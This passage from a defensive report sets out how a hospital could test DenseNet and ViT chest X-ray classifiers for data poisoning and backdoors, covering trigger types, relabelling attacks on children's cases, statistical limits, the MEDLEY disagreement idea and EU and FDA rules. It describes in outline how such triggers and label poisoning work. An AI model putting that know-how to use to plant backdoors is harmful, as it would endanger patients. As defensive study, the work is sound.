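The choice of architecture doesn't change staff access to the archive, but it does affect which encoder the hospital is likely to reuse. ViTs depend more on large-scale pretraining, so a hospital that chooses one is more likely to need weights someone else trained. The hospital should record who trained each encoder, on what data, and who has modified it since. It can also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the file does, with the one the publisher lists. This check detects an altered copy but not poison in the publisher's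 training data.

Abtahi and colleagues use this kind of provenance tracking as their main defence against poisoned vendor models and adversarial testing at deployment as their second. If the DenseNet's encoder has a documented history and the ViT's comes from an anonymous upload, that difference could easily matter more than any later test result.

### Which wrong answer would do harm

For a triage model, the most dangerous error is a pneumonia labelled "routine", because the patient then waits longer for a radiologist. The tests should therefore use "routine" as the attacker's class. The opposite error does less harm to any one patient, but a model that labels nearly every X-ray "urgent" no longer helps anyone get seen sooner.

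For both the DenseNet and the ViT, the harm from an error also depends on how the hospital uses the model. Here a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so a successful attack causes a delay. If the hospital let the model clear X-rays as normal without a radiologist reading them, an attack with the same ASR could cause pneumonia to be missed entirely.

The hospital should also set a limit for each patient group, because an attack on one group may need no artificial trigger. If an attacker relabels only children's pneumonias as "routine", the model can learn to use chest size to identify which pneumonias to ignore. Covering a suspicious region or removing squares of the image won't help, because the attacker has added no pattern to the image, so ViTs lose the advantage they have shown with some of those defences.

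It is best to set the limits before seeing any results. This hospital allows a trigger to change fewer than 5% of urgent results, and allows the share of missed pneumonias in any group to rise by no more than 5 percentage points.

### Which poisoning tests to run

The hospital copies its training data to a computer with no connection to the clinical network and adds known poison to the copy. It trains each candidate model on the poisoned copy and, as a control, separately on the clean data. It marks every altered image so that none is returned to the archive by mistake, and deletes the poisoned models afterwards.

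The hospital is choosing between two particular models, so it should test each one with the encoder and settings it would have in real use. A study of architecture would instead have to match the networks' pretraining and training settings. If the ViT does better, the hospital won't know whether self-attention or pretraining was responsible, but it can choose a model without knowing this. It will need to repeat the tests if it later changes the encoder.

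Architecture affects the choice of triggers more than it affects any other part of the tests. The hospital should test the same square trigger both aligned with the ViT's token grid and shifted off it, as well as a faint pattern over the whole image, because Yuan and colleagues' ViTs and ResNets responded differently to these triggers. It should also test both candidate models with a trigger that looks like an ordinary mark, such as the letter that shows the patient's left or right side, because radiologists expect to see such marks.

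The table gives invented figures for what the hospital might find with 300 poisoned images. For the triggers, the hospital adds each one to 300 pneumonia X-rays that the model classifies as urgent without it, and counts how many change to "routine". For the patient group, it relabels only children's pneumonia X-rays in the training data and tests the model on 60 others from children with pneumonia.

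| Result | DenseNet | ViT |
|---|---:|---:|
| ASR, square aligned with the token grid | 62% | 71% |
| ASR, same square shifted off the grid | 63% | 58% |
| ASR, faint pattern over the whole image | 74% | 22% |
| Children's pneumonias missed (10% before poisoning) | 42% | 38% |
| X-rays with the square that screening flags | 70% | 88% |
| Clean X-rays that screening flags | 11% | 3% |

The ViT would seem more vulnerable than the DenseNet if a tester tried only the aligned square, and much safer if they tried only the faint pattern. The numbers of missed cases in children, 25 and 23, are far too close to separate the models. The clearest practical difference is in false alarms. With 200 X-rays a day, screening would send staff about 22 clean images with the DenseNet and 6 with the ViT.

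Neither model meets the hospital's limits, so choosing the ViT would not solve the problem. A better first step is to reduce the number of images that one person can alter, for example by requiring a second person to approve label changes. Suppose this cuts the estimate from 300 images to 30. If both models pass when the hospital repeats the tests with 30, it can choose between them on clinical grounds, but if only one passes, that is a good security reason to prefer it.

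### What no successes in 300 images can prove

Suppose that in the repeated test, the square changes none of the ViT's 300 urgent results. The true ASR could still be slightly above zero. If it is $p$, and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest ASR that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

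The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ASR is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of images approximates this limit. A single success would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation depends on how the hospital counts successes. The hospital uses only X-rays that the model classifies as urgent without the trigger, so that ordinary misses are not counted. It should also use only one X-ray per patient, because two images of the same chest are not independent.

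The limit is weaker for small groups. If 60 of the 300 X-rays come from children and the attack succeeds on none of them, the upper limit on their ASR is still 4.9%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the trigger that the hospital tested. For example, when 1% of the training data was poisoned in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the attention-optimised pattern always worked, but a hospital testing the white square on 300 images would have had about a 94% chance of seeing no successes.

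All 300 images also test the same trained model. Another training run, with different poisoned images or starting values, might produce a model that has learned the trigger. If the hospital trains ten models and the attack fails on every one, the same formula with 10 in place of 300 gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of runs in which the attack would work. Ten runs with 30 images each would therefore provide better evidence about the risk from future retraining than one run with 300.

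The result is even weaker evidence when the model comes finished from a vendor, because the hospital doesn't know what trigger an attacker might have used. If a white square never triggers an attack in testing, that rules out a backdoor that responds to that square and very little else.

### Which defences to verify

The architecture determines which tools the hospital can run. Several pruning methods rely on batch normalisation, which DenseNet-121 has and ordinary ViTs lack. Heatmaps based on attention weights work only on the ViT. Screening by removing squares of the image requires separate thresholds for each model, set on the hospital's clean X-rays.

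Whatever tool it chooses, the hospital should measure how many pneumonia cases the model detects with the defence switched on, since covering part of an X-ray can hide the disease.

A defence also needs testing even if a security framework recommends it. For poisoned radiology data, Abtahi and colleagues list input validation and spectral signatures as the primary defence. Spectral signatures, a method that searches for outliers in a model's features, did poorly in BackdoorBench. The method may do better on X-rays, but the hospital would have to show this using poisoned samples it planted itself.

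Checks on the data work the same way for both architectures. Suppose a radiologist rereads a random sample of 400 of the 40,000 training X-rays, 300 of which an attacker has relabelled. The chance of finding at least one of these is

$$1 - (1-0.0075)^{400} \approx 0.95$$

The radiologist could find a relabelled image and still mistake it for an ordinary error. The sample would contain three relabelled images on average, and about 12 ordinary errors if 3% of the labels are honestly wrong. The radiologist should therefore look for what the errors have in common, such as the same source, the same wrong diagnosis or a mark on the image. Clean-label poison would pass this check because its labels are correct.

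### Running two architectures side by side

Since the two models respond differently to some triggers, the hospital might use both and treat disagreement between them as a possible sign of poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues propose such a system, called MEDLEY.

In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) originally proposed MEDLEY as a way to show doctors the conclusions of many models instead of combining them into one, so that a correct minority opinion would not disappear. Their demonstrator gave text descriptions of invented patients to more than 30 language models. Across 12 cases, the share of models that agreed on the main diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. The demonstrator included no imaging or poisoned models, but its results suggest that disagreement is common even without an attack.

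Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by comparing a hospital's current model with its previous versions and with models from other vendors. They argue that models with different architectures, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness, so an attacker who poisons one dataset or architecture will affect only some of them. They label every configuration "unvalidated" and have not assessed how much computing this would require or whether doctors could manage the alerts.

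The argument works if the models were trained on separate data. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the data for one model, which now misses 95% of pneumonias that carry the trigger. The other model was trained on clean data and misses its usual 10%. The two disagree whenever exactly one misses the disease. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of these cases.

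| Pneumonia X-ray | Chance that the models disagree |
|---|---:|
| No trigger | 18% |
| Trigger, one model poisoned | 86% |
| Trigger, both models poisoned | 9.5% |

If both models were trained on the same poisoned X-rays and each independently misses 95% of triggered pneumonias, both would miss about 90% of them, and the models would disagree on only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. That is about half the disagreement rate on ordinary pneumonias, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off less often on the attacked images.

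Real models' errors are not fully independent, since a faint pneumonia is hard for any of them. But this is no reason to expect a shared backdoor to make the models disagree more. In tests by Doan and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, CNNs and ViTs learned the same backdoors.

Using different architectures does help when only one of them learns the trigger, as with the faint pattern in the hospital's test. A small number of poisoned images might also be enough to affect one model but not the other. However, the hospital can't count on the attacker choosing a trigger that only one model learns.

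One of MEDLEY's rules could hide an attack. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if several architectures agree with each other but not with older versions, the cause is probably a legitimate change, such as new medical practice. Retraining both models on a newly poisoned archive would produce the same pattern. So when all the new models differ from the old one, the hospital should inspect the X-rays added since the last version before accepting the change.

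The number of alerts is another problem. Two models that are each 90% accurate disagree on 18% of X-rays if their errors are independent, or 36 a day at this hospital. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that expert radiologists disagree with each other on only about 3% to 5% of cases. They therefore suggest that staff look for changes in the pattern of disagreements, such as a sudden rise in one patient group, instead of investigating each case. This could reveal an attack on all children with pneumonia, but an attack that uses a trigger on one patient a month would not produce a noticeable pattern.

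A third model would help show which of the two is wrong if it was trained on separate data. If two of the three share poisoned data, a majority vote would favour the backdoor. The models also need separate encoders and labels. Two hospitals that share no X-rays may still make the same labelling mistakes if they extract labels from reports with the same faulty software.

### Models that show their measurements

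Whether a system uses a CNN or a ViT could matter less than whether it produces measurements a person can check before it gives a diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues recommend systems that do this, and their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. If poisoning moved a landmark to an impossible position, a simple rule could catch it.

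A chest X-ray system could similarly check for an enlarged heart by outlining the heart and chest and dividing the heart's width by the chest's. Doctors commonly treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. A heart 16 centimetres wide in a 30-centimetre chest has a ratio of 0.53. If a backdoor moved the outline inwards so that the heart measured 14.7 centimetres, the ratio would fall to 0.49. Both values are anatomically possible, so an automatic check would accept either, but a radiologist looking at the outline could see that it cut through the heart.

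Pneumonia has no single measurement of this kind, so the approach would not replace either candidate here. Abtahi and colleagues also offer no poisoning tests to support the approach, only examples of how such systems work.

### What to monitor after release

Every time the hospital retrains its model on new X-rays, an attacker has another chance to poison the training data. The hospital should keep a fixed set of test images with independently checked labels, store it where the people who supply training data can't edit it, and test each new version of the model on it before release. It should also keep the previous version for comparison and in case it needs to switch back quickly.

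A fixed test set won't contain an unknown trigger, so the hospital also has to follow what happens to patients. Suppose it sees ten children with pneumonia a month, and poisoning raises the share that the model misses from 10% to 40%. The expected number of misses over two months rises from 2 to 8. If the hospital investigated whenever it found six or more misses among the 20 cases, it would detect this change about 87% of the time. An unpoisoned model would reach six misses by chance in about 1% of two-month periods.

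Two months is much shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimate for many attacks, but it assumes that the hospital learns each child's true diagnosis promptly, records it next to the model's answer and counts children separately. Neither the two-month figure nor these assumptions depend on whether the model is a DenseNet or a ViT.

The architecture affects a few of the technical records. Attention maps are available only for the ViT, and the screening thresholds for removed squares must change with each new version of either model. Changing the encoder should trigger a new full assessment, even if the architecture stays the same.

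### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article also covers the manipulation of pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning, so it applies to a poisoned encoder.

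Article 15 doesn't mention any architecture, name a poisoning test or set a maximum ASR. It requires manufacturers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its resistance to poisoning, so a hospital would have to ask for those results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

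The article also says that technical redundancy, such as a backup plan, may help make a system robust against errors and faults. A second model could provide this redundancy, but it would be a poor backup against poisoning if it had been trained on the same data, as the calculation for two models shows.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will not apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Most AI-based medical devices will count as high-risk because EU device law requires an independent body to assess them, as Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. A model that a hospital builds for its own use may not need that assessment, so it could fall outside the high-risk category.

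The rules apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly from then on. Replacing a DenseNet with a ViT might count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter to some public hospitals.

The requirements may change before 2028. The new regulation lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. A further Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says that the European Parliament's public health committee voted to back removing duplicate requirements and to ask the Commission to write AI rules specifically for medical devices. The full Parliament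 had not yet voted at the time of the report, and negotiations with member states would follow.

In the United States, the main document on AI devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft whose recommendations are not legally binding. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats the draft covers. Both threats apply to CNNs and ViTs. The draft supplements the FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which covers how manufacturers should design secure devices of any kind and what security information to submit before sale.

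Manufacturers may face detailed questions even though the guidance isn't binding. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and only a single USB port. A device that never goes online can still contain a poisoned model, because the poison enters through the training data.

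NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a reference for describing attacks and sets no requirements for manufacturers or hospitals. It classifies attacks by whether the system makes predictions or generates content, so a DenseNet and a ViT that sort X-rays belong to the same type.
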